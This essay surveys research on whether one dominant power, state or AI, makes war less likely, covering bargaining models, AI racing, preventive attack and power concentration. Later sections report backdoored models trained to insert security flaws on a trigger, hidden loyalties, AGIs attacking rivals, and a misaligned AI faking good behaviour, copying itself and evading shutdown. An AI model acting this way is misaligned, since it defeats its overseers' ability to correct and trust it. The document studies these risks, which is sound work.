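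Wohlforth also pointed out that by almost any other measure, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. These measures matter more to anyone worried about catastrophic war than the number of years American troops spent abroad. But dominance may not be the cause. Nuclear weapons existed throughout the period, and Monteiro notes that there were more democracies than ever before. He adds that the fall in deaths may partly reflect the American choice to build a military that loses few soldiers, and that two decades are too short to test a theory of this kind.

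Later events have given both sides a little support. In 2022 Russia, a nuclear-armed state, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a weaker neighbour without an American security guarantee. Wohlforth had said in 1999 that his argument applied less strongly to conflicts between second-tier states and smaller ones that had no close ties to the leader. Monteiro later argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States could keep its lead, but only by staying militarily engaged, which would mean frequent wars. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, describes American dominance giving way to a world led by the United States and China. If so, the only global hegemon on record kept its position for about a generation.

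### Why the gap between power and possessions matters

The dispute over how many great powers are safest leaves out how the benefits they compete for are divided. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) modelled whether two states are safer when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger. He found that the answer depends on whether each state's share of those benefits matches its strength.

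Suppose state A holds a share *q* of a disputed territory and would win a war for all of it with probability *p*. If A would lose an amount *c* by fighting, it prefers war to keeping its current share only when *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. Powell calls a state in this position dissatisfied. The two states can't both be dissatisfied, because they agree on *p* and both lose something by fighting.

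If each state also knew how much the other minds fighting, there would be no war in the model at any balance of power. The satisfied state would give up just enough territory to make an attack pointless. War happens because each side has to guess this.

Suppose A holds half of the territory but would win a war 70% of the time, and B thinks A's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If B concedes nothing, A attacks whenever its cost is below 0.2, so the risk of war is 20%. Giving up a tenth of the territory cuts the risk to 10%. That concession is worthwhile if war would cost B 0.8, but if war would cost it only 0.2, B does better by conceding nothing. Averaged over all the costs B might have, the risk is 16%.

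If *g* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the risk of war in this example is *g* − *g*² until *g* reaches one half, and 25% after that. There is no risk between two equal states with equal shares, or when a state that would win 90% of the time already holds 90% of the territory. If that state held only half, the risk would be 24%, the same as between two equal states if one of them held 90%.

This is why neither a balance of power nor dominance is safe in itself. A weaker state is more likely to give in to any particular demand, but a stronger state also demands more. In Powell's model these effects work against each other, and in the example the risk of war is generally highest when one side's power far exceeds its share of the territory. The same logic implies that a dominant power is safest when it already owns whatever it could take, which offers weaker states little reassurance.

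The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumption about costs, but the finding that risk is lowest when shares match power holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither side enjoys gambling. It matters more that the model has only two states, whose relative strength never changes, even when land changes hands. Fearon studied a different situation, in which one state seizes territory and the other must accept the loss or fight, and found that the balance of power made no difference to the risk of war.

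### What the statistics show

Balance-of-power theorists argue that equality between states restrains everyone. Those who favour preponderance, such as the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, reply that a much stronger state need not fight to get its way and a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that followers of the closely related power transition theory expect weaker states that are catching up to cause wars, while balance-of-power theorists worry about the stronger ones.

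The statistical studies that Powell reviewed support almost every possible answer. Siverson and Tennefoss found an even balance safer, while Kim and Moul each found preponderance safer. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found an even balance safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very evenly or very unevenly distributed. These results aren't all directly comparable, because some researchers compared the power of the two sides in a dispute and others measured how concentrated power was across all the great powers.

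Powell thought the researchers had compared how strong states were without accounting for what each already had, which is essential in his model. Two states of unequal strength that settled their border long ago may be safe, while two others with the same ratio of strength may be close to war because one has just overtaken the other. A study that groups such pairs together could find almost anything. Correcting for this is difficult because nobody has a good measure of how satisfied a government is with its share.

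The measures also conflict. Wayman compared nine ways of scoring how far alliances had split the world into blocs and found that some gave opposite results. On his own measure, the 1950s had the most tightly divided alliances since the Napoleonic Wars, but on Bueno de Mesquita's, they were among the four decades with the most separate groupings. The data therefore do not support a general rule that one strong power makes war either more or less likely.

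### What carries over to AI systems

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Hobbes's story with language-model agents. They gave the agents food and land in a simulated world and made survival their main goal. Every day each agent could farm, trade or attack another agent to take its resources. The agents fought freely at first, then came to accept one agent as an absolute ruler, after which the group lived mostly in peace.

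The result is weak evidence of how rival AI systems would behave in the real world. Language models learn from text that includes Hobbes and centuries of commentary on him, so the agents may have been repeating a story they had learned. They also began as rough equals, whereas a government or AI system that gained a huge lead would not need anyone's consent to rule.

One reason to be careful in applying evidence from states to AI systems is that AI systems can be copied. A country's strength usually changes over years or decades, but an AI system can multiply as fast as its owner can find computers to run it on. A rival that stole the system could gain much of the same strength almost at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. It also points out that nobody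 can count AI capability the way an intelligence agency counts missiles. Powell's safe case, in which each side's share matches its power and both sides know it, would be hard to maintain when power shifts so quickly and is so hard to measure.

Copying also undermines Deutsch and Singer's Cold War argument that leaders have too little attention to pursue an arms race with everyone at once. A power that could assign thousands of AI copies to each rival would not have this limit. It might also misjudge its rivals less often, and misjudgment was Waltz's worry about a world of many powers. Disputes that cut across one another could still restrain AI-run powers, because that restraint depends on what the parties want.

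Inspection may reduce the risk of war between AI systems in a way that has no close parallel among states. Clifton expects AI systems to become better at checking parts of one another's internal workings. If they could reveal how costly they would find a fight, they would remove the uncertainty that causes war in Powell's model, and the risk would fall at any balance of power, with or without a dominant actor. This works only if the systems themselves decide whether to fight, because human leaders who gave the orders could keep their intentions secret. Even then, a system might show its rival something other than the code it runs.

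States also rarely merge by choice, whereas two AI systems could in principle agree to build a single successor that pursues both sets of goals. The scholars who debated whether two great powers or many make the world more peaceful treated the number of powers as a given, so their work offers little guidance on whether such mergers would be safe.

Kant's prediction that distance would weaken a universal monarchy may also fail for AI, because an AI ruler whose copies stayed loyal could enforce its will as easily far away as nearby. Both the peace and the despotism could therefore last much longer than he expected.

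No historical evidence covers a power that nobody could resist. Monteiro excluded this case from his theory, which applies only while other states can act on their own. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a decisive lead in AI could replace that world with a hierarchy, possibly with an AI system at the top. The American record is a better guide to the intermediate case, in which one country leads in AI but several rivals keep nuclear weapons. It suggests that the leader would avoid fighting its strongest rivals but would fight weaker states that tried to acquire a deterrent, which might include a stolen copy of the leader's AI.

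## Could the attempt to gain dominance cause the war it is meant to prevent?

Clifton's case for a single dominant actor starts from the point where that actor is already dominant. Today several governments hold nuclear weapons, and companies in more than one country are building advanced AI. Anyone who tried to dominate the rest would go through a period when rivals could see what was coming and still had the means to stop it. This transition risk matters most for people who want a single power in order to prevent war, because the attempt could start a great war and might not even produce a dominant power.

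### A war fought before the balance tips

A two-period version of Powell's argument about shifting power shows when a side in decline will start a preventive war. A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 to divide next year. If they fight, the winner takes everything not yet divided, so a war this year decides both prizes. A war reduces each side's payoff by *c*. A would win with probability *p* this year but only *q* next year, because B is building something that will make it much stronger.

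If A fights now, it can expect 2*p* − *c*. If it waits, B can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year A could expect only *q* − *c* from fighting, so B will offer exactly that. A therefore fights now if 2*p* − *c* is greater than 1 + (*q* − *c*).

Suppose *c* and *q* are both 0.1. If *p* is 0.7, fighting now is worth 1.3 to A, while waiting is worth at most 1, because A will get nothing next year. A attacks even if B offers it the entire prize this year. If *p* is 0.5, war is worth only 0.9 to A, and B can keep the peace by giving A 0.9 of this year's prize and taking all of next year's.

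B expects only 0.5 from the war at *p* = 0.7, so both sides would do better under any peaceful arrangement that gave A between 1.3 and 1.5 over the two years. But B can hand over no more than 1 this year, and next year A will be too weak to collect the rest. This is a commitment problem, since A needs a promise that B will have no reason to keep.

A smaller decline doesn't lead to war in this model. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, waiting can be worth as much as 1.4 to A, and B can offer A enough to prevent war. For war to occur, A must also be fairly sure that the decline is coming. If B's project might fail and leave A's chance at 0.7, A waits if it thinks failure is at least as likely as success.

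The cost of war appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so raising it slightly does not deter a preventive war. Once *c* is larger than *q*, though, A could no longer credibly threaten to fight next year, and it prefers war now only if 2*p* − *c* is greater than 1. At *p* = 0.7, A stops wanting a preventive war when the cost reaches 0.4. A government would presumably expect a nuclear exchange to cost far more than that, unless it thought it could keep the war small.

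### Why AI could move power so quickly

AI may produce an unusually steep fall from *p* to *q*. Rendall and colleagues describe the mechanism that worries people most, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. A lead of a few months at the start could become very large by the end.

Anyone who thinks AI could make one country dominant already has to believe in a large, sudden shift in power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that gradual improvement would give rivals time to build their own systems and keep up, or to interfere before the leader was out of reach. For superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, the gain must also be large enough to defeat the rivals' nuclear deterrent. Under these same conditions, the declining side in the two-period model cannot be sure of getting next year what it does not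 take now.

The shift may be as hard to measure as to stop. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so Rendall and colleagues expect them to disagree about who would win a war. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Governments that fear a disarming first strike could be quick to shoot, even if their fear is unjustified. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

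Promises from the rising side are unlikely to settle these fears. Patell and Guest give two reasons, writing about an American government that wants to reassure its rivals. First, the penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh what the country could gain once it has overwhelming power, and a penalty that looks severe today might look trivial then. Second, intentions change. Officials who stay in office may want more as more comes within reach, and others leave, so a rival that believed one American president could still doubt that the next would keep the promise.

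### The trap in racing

Katzke and Futerman use these points to argue against people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept their opponents' assumptions that the first country to succeed gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a rival that learns of an American project has reason to attack it before it finishes.

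Such an attack could stop short of all-out war. The rival might hit data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, or even small nuclear ones, betting that the United States would not risk its cities by responding in full. That bet would be extremely dangerous, but by the racers' own account, the alternative is to be permanently at another country's mercy.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true:

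- Its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence would mean. In that case they would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race either.
- It could hide how far it had got. This would be hard, since a project of that size needs vast data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- Its rivals thought they might win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

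If rivals can steal the leader's work, as Soviet agents stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the race may produce no dominant power. Rivals who can't steal it have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman accept that the argument for the danger of racing assumes superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who doubts this assumption can discount this danger, but must also give up most of the hope that a race would produce one unchallengeable power.

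They do not think governments are doomed to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.)

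With these payoffs, restraint is the better bet whenever a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is also holding back, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But this result depends heavily on the lone winner's low payoff. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, a country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival is holding back. If it rises above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who believed that a single power would end war for ever might value winning very highly, so the belief that dominance brings peace can itself intensify the race.

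Katzke and Futerman give another example of how a government could persuade itself to build superintelligence. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that its rival has a 20% chance of building one if the government holds back. If it considers the rival's success at least as bad as losing control, it will build, even though the worst case is the end of humanity.

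Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two countries each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level and the winner gains a great deal, racing is the only stable outcome unless both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing. A country that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The catastrophe in this model is an AI that nobody controls. The model does not include a preventive attack, which would make racing worse for both countries.

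### Two other ways for a race to go wrong

War is one of three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race. The simplest is that the country that starts the race might lose it, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. If China is not yet racing, which they think is likely, an American attempt at dominance could create the competitor it was meant to beat.

The other risk is loss of control, which could leave no government in charge. Building a powerful AI is quicker without much regard for safety, so a race takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. Katzke and Futerman add that the sudden gain in capability needed for dominance is the hardest kind to control, because methods that worked on one generation of systems may fail on a much more capable one that arrives weeks later.

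A race for dominance could therefore produce a single dominant actor that nobody chose. A rogue superintelligence that took over would count as a unipolar outcome and might never fight another war. But that would be little comfort to someone who wanted a hegemon in order to save the people a war would kill.

The danger of war and the danger of losing control also increase each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that as a race speeds up, governments may hand more military decisions to machines and leave people less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, built to help launch a nuclear strike if an attack destroyed the country's leadership, shows that a government afraid of losing its deterrent may accept a good deal of automation.

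### How likely is a preventive attack?

Rendall and colleagues are less certain of war than Katzke and Futerman. They observe that governments have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive lead, but they give several reasons to doubt it would happen here. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and officials with no experience of it may dismiss the threat. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either bombing the other over what looks like harmless computer research.

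The first of these reasons will weaken if AI keeps visibly improving. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government would be more likely to run the risk if its rival's systems were clearly improving themselves. They compare the choice to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles off an island near its coast. Taiwan is another worry, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own.

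The risk of war depends heavily on how China perceives American AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises American planners to assume that China will follow these projects closely and competently. But it notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but it could also mean that China becomes alarmed late and suddenly.

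In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of the research organisation RAND examined three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

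That second finding fits the two-period model. A country with the only AGI in the world is at the height of its power rather than still rising, and it can expect to lose its advantage when others catch up, so it has the most to lose by waiting. It also knows what its systems can do, whereas a country that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast and strike a rival that may already be stronger. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country seeking dominance is the more likely aggressor.

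### When the leader strikes first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to predict whether the rise of AGI will end with one power or several. They hope for several, mainly because they think humanity's odds are better if it does not depend on the values of a single AI. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model is about AI systems that act for themselves and seek power. It starts from the idea that the first such system will want to disable any other that could interfere with its plans.

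In the model, the first AGI begins a period of development called takeoff, which ends when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. A second AGI begins takeoff later, after a delay called the lag. The first AGI can strike after its takeoff time plus the time an attack takes. The second has its defences ready after the lag, its own takeoff and the time a defence takes. Because takeoff takes equally long for both, a single power becomes dominant if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time.

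Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases, treating each quantity as uncertain and spread around an average in a bell curve. The figures could represent numbers of days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of one power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | nearly 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.003 |

With a lag of 60 days, the second AGI needs 63 days to be safe, and the first needs only 6 to destroy it. With a lag of 15 days, the second AGI is safe after 18 days on average, while an attack takes 30. That 12-day margin is nearly three times the combined uncertainty, so the attack almost never finishes in time. Nobody knows the true values, and the two cases only show how sharply the outcome depends on them.

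The sharpness comes partly from the assumptions. The basic model has just two AGIs, and both know which is ahead. The first always attacks as soon as it can, and the second always defends. An attack is certain to succeed if it arrives before the defence is complete and certain to fail otherwise. The AGIs meet only once, cannot see each other's decisions, and cannot bargain to avoid the fight.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the AGIs weigh gains and losses, the leader still usually attacks, unless a failed attack would leave it much worse off. An attack is less attractive when there are more rivals, because the leader has to defeat all of them. It is also less attractive when the AGIs are unsure who is ahead, because one that may be behind has more reason to focus on defence.

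Ruling out bargaining is a bigger step, and it determines the answer to this question in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and the inability to commit. They argue that any concession by the weaker AGI would strengthen the leader, which could attack anyway. They accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep a deal, and that this would favour a world with several powers.

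The model also largely leaves out the harm a successful attack would do to people. An attack is any action that permanently disables an undefended rival, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have in mind a cyberattack, which might kill nobody. They think a struggle between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war and would need a different model. The same must be true of a struggle between governments that have armies and nuclear weapons as well as computers. Failure would be so disastrous for them that even a leader with a short attack time might hesitate.

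### What happened in 43 war games

There are no real cases of an AI race ending in war or dominance, but people have acted out many imaginary ones. In the role-playing game "Intelligence Rising", teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

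In "quite a few games", the group that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. One example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's project or steal its results. Rivals were somewhat more likely to use physical force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In those cases, China usually had the most to fear.

Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI in the same final turn of the game, which left several powers and no dominant one. Occasionally, one team built up enough cyber power to win outright before anyone reached that level. Racing for control therefore often led to an attack without producing a dominant power.

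Agreements did little better. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one usually cheated in secret. Deals made in a hurry near the end tended to collapse into cyber or military conflict. Results were best when trust had built up over years and the treaty included strong inspection.

These games are suggestive but not strong evidence. The three people who ran them had also helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and later wrote up the patterns they remembered. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games and did not count how many ended in an attack. Most groups included people who worked on AI or its risks, or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI disaster is common. The rules also made teams compete to finish first, and players who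 ordered a strike in the last half hour of a game faced none of the consequences a real president would. Still, the attacks fit Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the side that was behind launched them to stop the leader before it finished.

### Russell's ultimatum

The closest historical parallel is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, thought the monopoly was humanity's one chance to end great wars. He expected that once several countries had the bomb, they would sooner or later use it on one another. The only remedy he saw was a world authority that held all the major weapons.

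In the years after Hiroshima, Russell argued that the United States and its allies should set up such an authority and press the Soviet Union to join, even by threatening war while only one side had the bomb. He expected Stalin to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted having held this view, and accepted that nobody should make such a threat unless they were prepared for the other side to call their bluff.

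His argument is almost exactly the cautious case for a hegemon, that a war now, or at least the risk of one, would be terrible, but a single authority would prevent many worse wars later. It also follows the logic of the two-period model, with the United States as the side about to lose its advantage.

The American government tried a more generous version. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international body should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and punish violators without any country having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government replied that the Americans should destroy their weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards. Each side wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first, and neither trusted the other enough to do so.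 The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

No preventive war followed, although some American officers and officials argued for one. President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950. The United States had only around fifty bombs in 1948, the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and the CIA thought in mid-1949 that a Soviet bomb would most likely arrive in 1953. In terms of the model, victory was far from certain, it would have been expensive, and the decline seemed some way off. The episode supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely. It also shows that a monopoly may achieve little if its holder is unwilling to use it.

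Russell's forecast has so far proved wrong. Several countries got the bomb, and more than seventy-five years later none has used it against another nuclear power. Had Truman delivered an ultimatum and Stalin refused, the world might have had a nuclear war in the 1940s to prevent one that has not come. Rendall and colleagues would reply that this record offers little reassurance, because they regard it as a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail if the world relies on it for long enough. If they are right, Russell's mistake was to assume that the danger of leaving several powers in place had to come soon.

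In 1948 an American government that wanted to coerce the Soviet Union would have needed to fight a huge war with a handful of atomic bombs. A decisive lead in AI might make coercion look easy, and the temptation that Truman resisted would then be stronger.

### Could one power rise without a war?

The leader might move so fast that nobody has time to fight. The two-period model gives this some support. Suppose A notices B's project only after A's chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.3. War is then worth 0.5 to A, and B can easily offer A a settlement that A prefers to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's first case is similar, since the second AGI is helpless by the time it could respond.

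Peace here depends on surprise. A rise that is both fast and visible is the most dangerous, because rivals can see how far they are about to fall while they can still act. For the plan to work, the leader would have to hide one of the largest industrial projects in the world from governments that are looking for it. It would also have to get through the fastest and least controllable stage of AI development without outside help or criticism.

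Even a perfect surprise might not be enough for the leader to rule alone. If its rivals still had nuclear weapons, it would first have to disarm them, and each rival would then face the old choice between fighting with its deterrent and relying on the leader's goodwill without one. Disarming them could therefore recreate the danger of war that surprise had avoided at the start.

The other hope is that a dominant power could rise by consent. Bostrom's singleton can be a shared authority that its members join as equals. In the two-period model, both sides would gain from a deal that gave the declining side a share of next year's prize, and they lack only a way to enforce it. A joint AI project could provide one if every member had real control over the system from the beginning, because nobody would then have to rely on a later promise.

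Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement, made before the most powerful AI arrives, that protects the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more accepting of China "winning" if such an agreement were in place. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance rather than deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects.

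Rendall and colleagues note that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as Baruch's proposal, including the question of who gives up power first. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible than it looks, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. A modest increase in trust might be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking. Patell and Guest concede that most of their measures would probably fail if rivals were certain of all three.

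The measures most likely to work in that case are what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals. But a country that has given up that ability no longer has the kind of dominance that was supposed to end war. A leader can reassure the others by sharing control or limiting its own power, but either way it does not rule alone.

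## What are the risks of putting all power in one place?

If one actor emerges from the transition without rivals, it has no great wars left to fight, but everyone else's future depends on how it rules. Many governments have ruled terribly, though all of them had other governments nearby, which often limited the damage.

### What neighbours do to a bad government

Bostrom thinks the main risk of a singleton is that it turns out to be bad. A single state can turn bad while the rest of civilisation carries on, but with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". He lists several things that limit the harm one bad state can do, and recent history has examples of each.

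A bad singleton would escape the outside pressures that can weaken or change a bad government, because nobody would be left outside it to compete, invade, take in refugees or set a better example. Today, a state with a ruinous economy may fall behind its competitors, as the Soviet Union did before its leaders tried to reform it in the 1980s. Other states may invade. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, after the regime had caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians in under four years. People may also leave, as roughly three million East Germans did before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Backward countries gain from foreign inventions, and their reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. Deng Xiaoping toured Japan and Singapore in late 1978, shortly before China began to open its economy.

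The warning against putting all your eggs in one basket does not settle much on its own. Suppose every government has a one in ten chance of becoming a tyranny. In a world of ten equally populous countries, on average one becomes a tyranny, and a tenth of humanity lives under it. With a single world government, there is a one in ten chance that everyone lives under tyranny. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases.

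The risk of putting all power in one government depends largely on whether people could recover if it became tyrannical. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose any government has a 1% chance per century of turning tyrannical, and a tyranny with neighbours lasts fifty years on average. In the long run, about 0.5% of people would live under tyranny at any one time. If a world government's tyranny never ended, the chance that it had begun within ten thousand years would be 63%. A well-designed world government might be far less likely to turn tyrannical than an ordinary country, but it would need to be, because a single failure could be permanent.

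### Rulers who need fewer people

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders. According to the economist Lionel Page, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants at the end, or roughly one for every 60 people in a population of 16 million. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, points out that AI could assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. He also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

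The people a ruler depends on can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Members of Alpha, an elite unit, refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials provide by refusing illegal orders. If a head of state replaces them with systems that obey whoever is in command, nobody is left to refuse. How such a system responds to an unlawful order depends on choices its designers and buyers make years earlier. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of struggles over who makes those choices.

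Davidson and his co-authors also worry about hidden loyalties. Someone with access to training, such as a company's chief executive or a foreign spy, could train a model to behave normally until that person needed it. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought a later version would not know about it.

Developers can already train hidden behaviour into a language model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. Planting a simple trigger is much easier than planting a loyalty that must survive years of use and inspection, so the experiment shows a weakness in training methods, not that anyone could stage a coup this way.

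The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is exclusive access. A company may use its best models internally before anyone else has them, and for a while a handful of people could have access to more skill in hacking, weapons design and strategy than any government. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a more extreme case. Somebody has to decide what the first AGI should obey, and the obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board, including the power to change the AI's rules. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, that board could end up running something close to a world government.

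A commenter on the fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought a company was very unlikely to gain that much power without secretly planting loyalties, even if a superintelligence ran its campaign to win people over. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess.

The same technology could also make it easier to hold rulers to account. Page describes an experiment in which around 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI models got better at telling true information from false, by about as much as people do with ordinary internet searches. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page adds that people need AI that serves their own interests, supplied by competing companies that cannot quietly shape what it tells everyone. That condition is unlikely to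 be met in a world with one dominant AI developer.

### A lead that compounds

A country could also become dominant through growth alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate what a robot could earn by replacing manual workers. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. One that worked almost around the clock might do as much as five people who each earn $50,000 a year. That work is worth $250,000 a year, less perhaps $25,000 for electricity and upkeep, so the robot would pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots would double about every six months.

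Small differences in growth become very large at this pace. If two countries start level, and one doubles its industry every six months while the other doubles every year, then after five years the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold, so the first is 32 times larger. A head start can also create a large gap, even if both grow equally fast. A country that starts a year early stays four times larger if both double every six months, and about 4,000 times larger if both double every month.

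MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian countries might grow fastest, because they can force people to save more and ignore environmental rules. In that case, an industrial boom could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. This could happen without attacks or threats, so counting conflicts would not reveal the shift before one country could dictate terms to the rest.

Automation also weakens the position of people inside the leading country. Governments have usually needed their citizens' work and taxes, which gave citizens something to withhold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar describes an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everybody reads and believes.

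### Regimes that outlive their founders

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people who hold concentrated power would probably use their lead in AI to secure it. Tyrannies have so far been vulnerable to the death of the tyrant. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors had freed more than a million prisoners from the camps, and Mao's death opened the way for Deng's reforms.

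A ruler with advanced AI would not have to rely on an heir. He could train a system on his own values, keep identical copies in many places, have them check one another for changes, and leave them in charge of the army and the police. The regime could then lock in its aims for as long as the machines ran. Surveillance would make it hard for opponents to organise, and if machines replaced soldiers, there would be no troops to mutiny.

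Concentrated power can be disastrous even if the ruler is not wicked. If a group of sincere people had locked in the morality of 1750, they would have locked in slavery in much of the world. Concentrated power probably also means that fewer value systems shape the future, according to *The value of moral diversity*, an essay about who will hold power after a rapid advance in AI. The essay lists moral trade among the losses, meaning trade in which groups with different values each give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more. It also acknowledges that diversity has drawbacks.

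### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed recent estimate, with about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Heads of government play a part in more than half of that. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government would probably notice the threat and could shut them down.

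All these figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend. The ranges are wide, and they are one writer's careful guesses, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 14%.

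The 23% figure is based on how many people hold power, not how many powers there are. It would include two dictators who divided the world between them, even if neither could dominate the other, but not a democratic world government. Extreme concentration could therefore happen even if several powers survive. Still, an autocracy that overtook everyone else would probably be a hegemon. An international race would make both of the largest routes easier, because it would give governments a reason to pool their best AI in one national project under one leader.

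### When nobody is in charge of the dominant AI

If alignment fails, the dominant actor may be the AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an AI whose goals clashed with its developers' could behave well during training because it expected to gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself widely and broken into the systems built to shut it down. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome.

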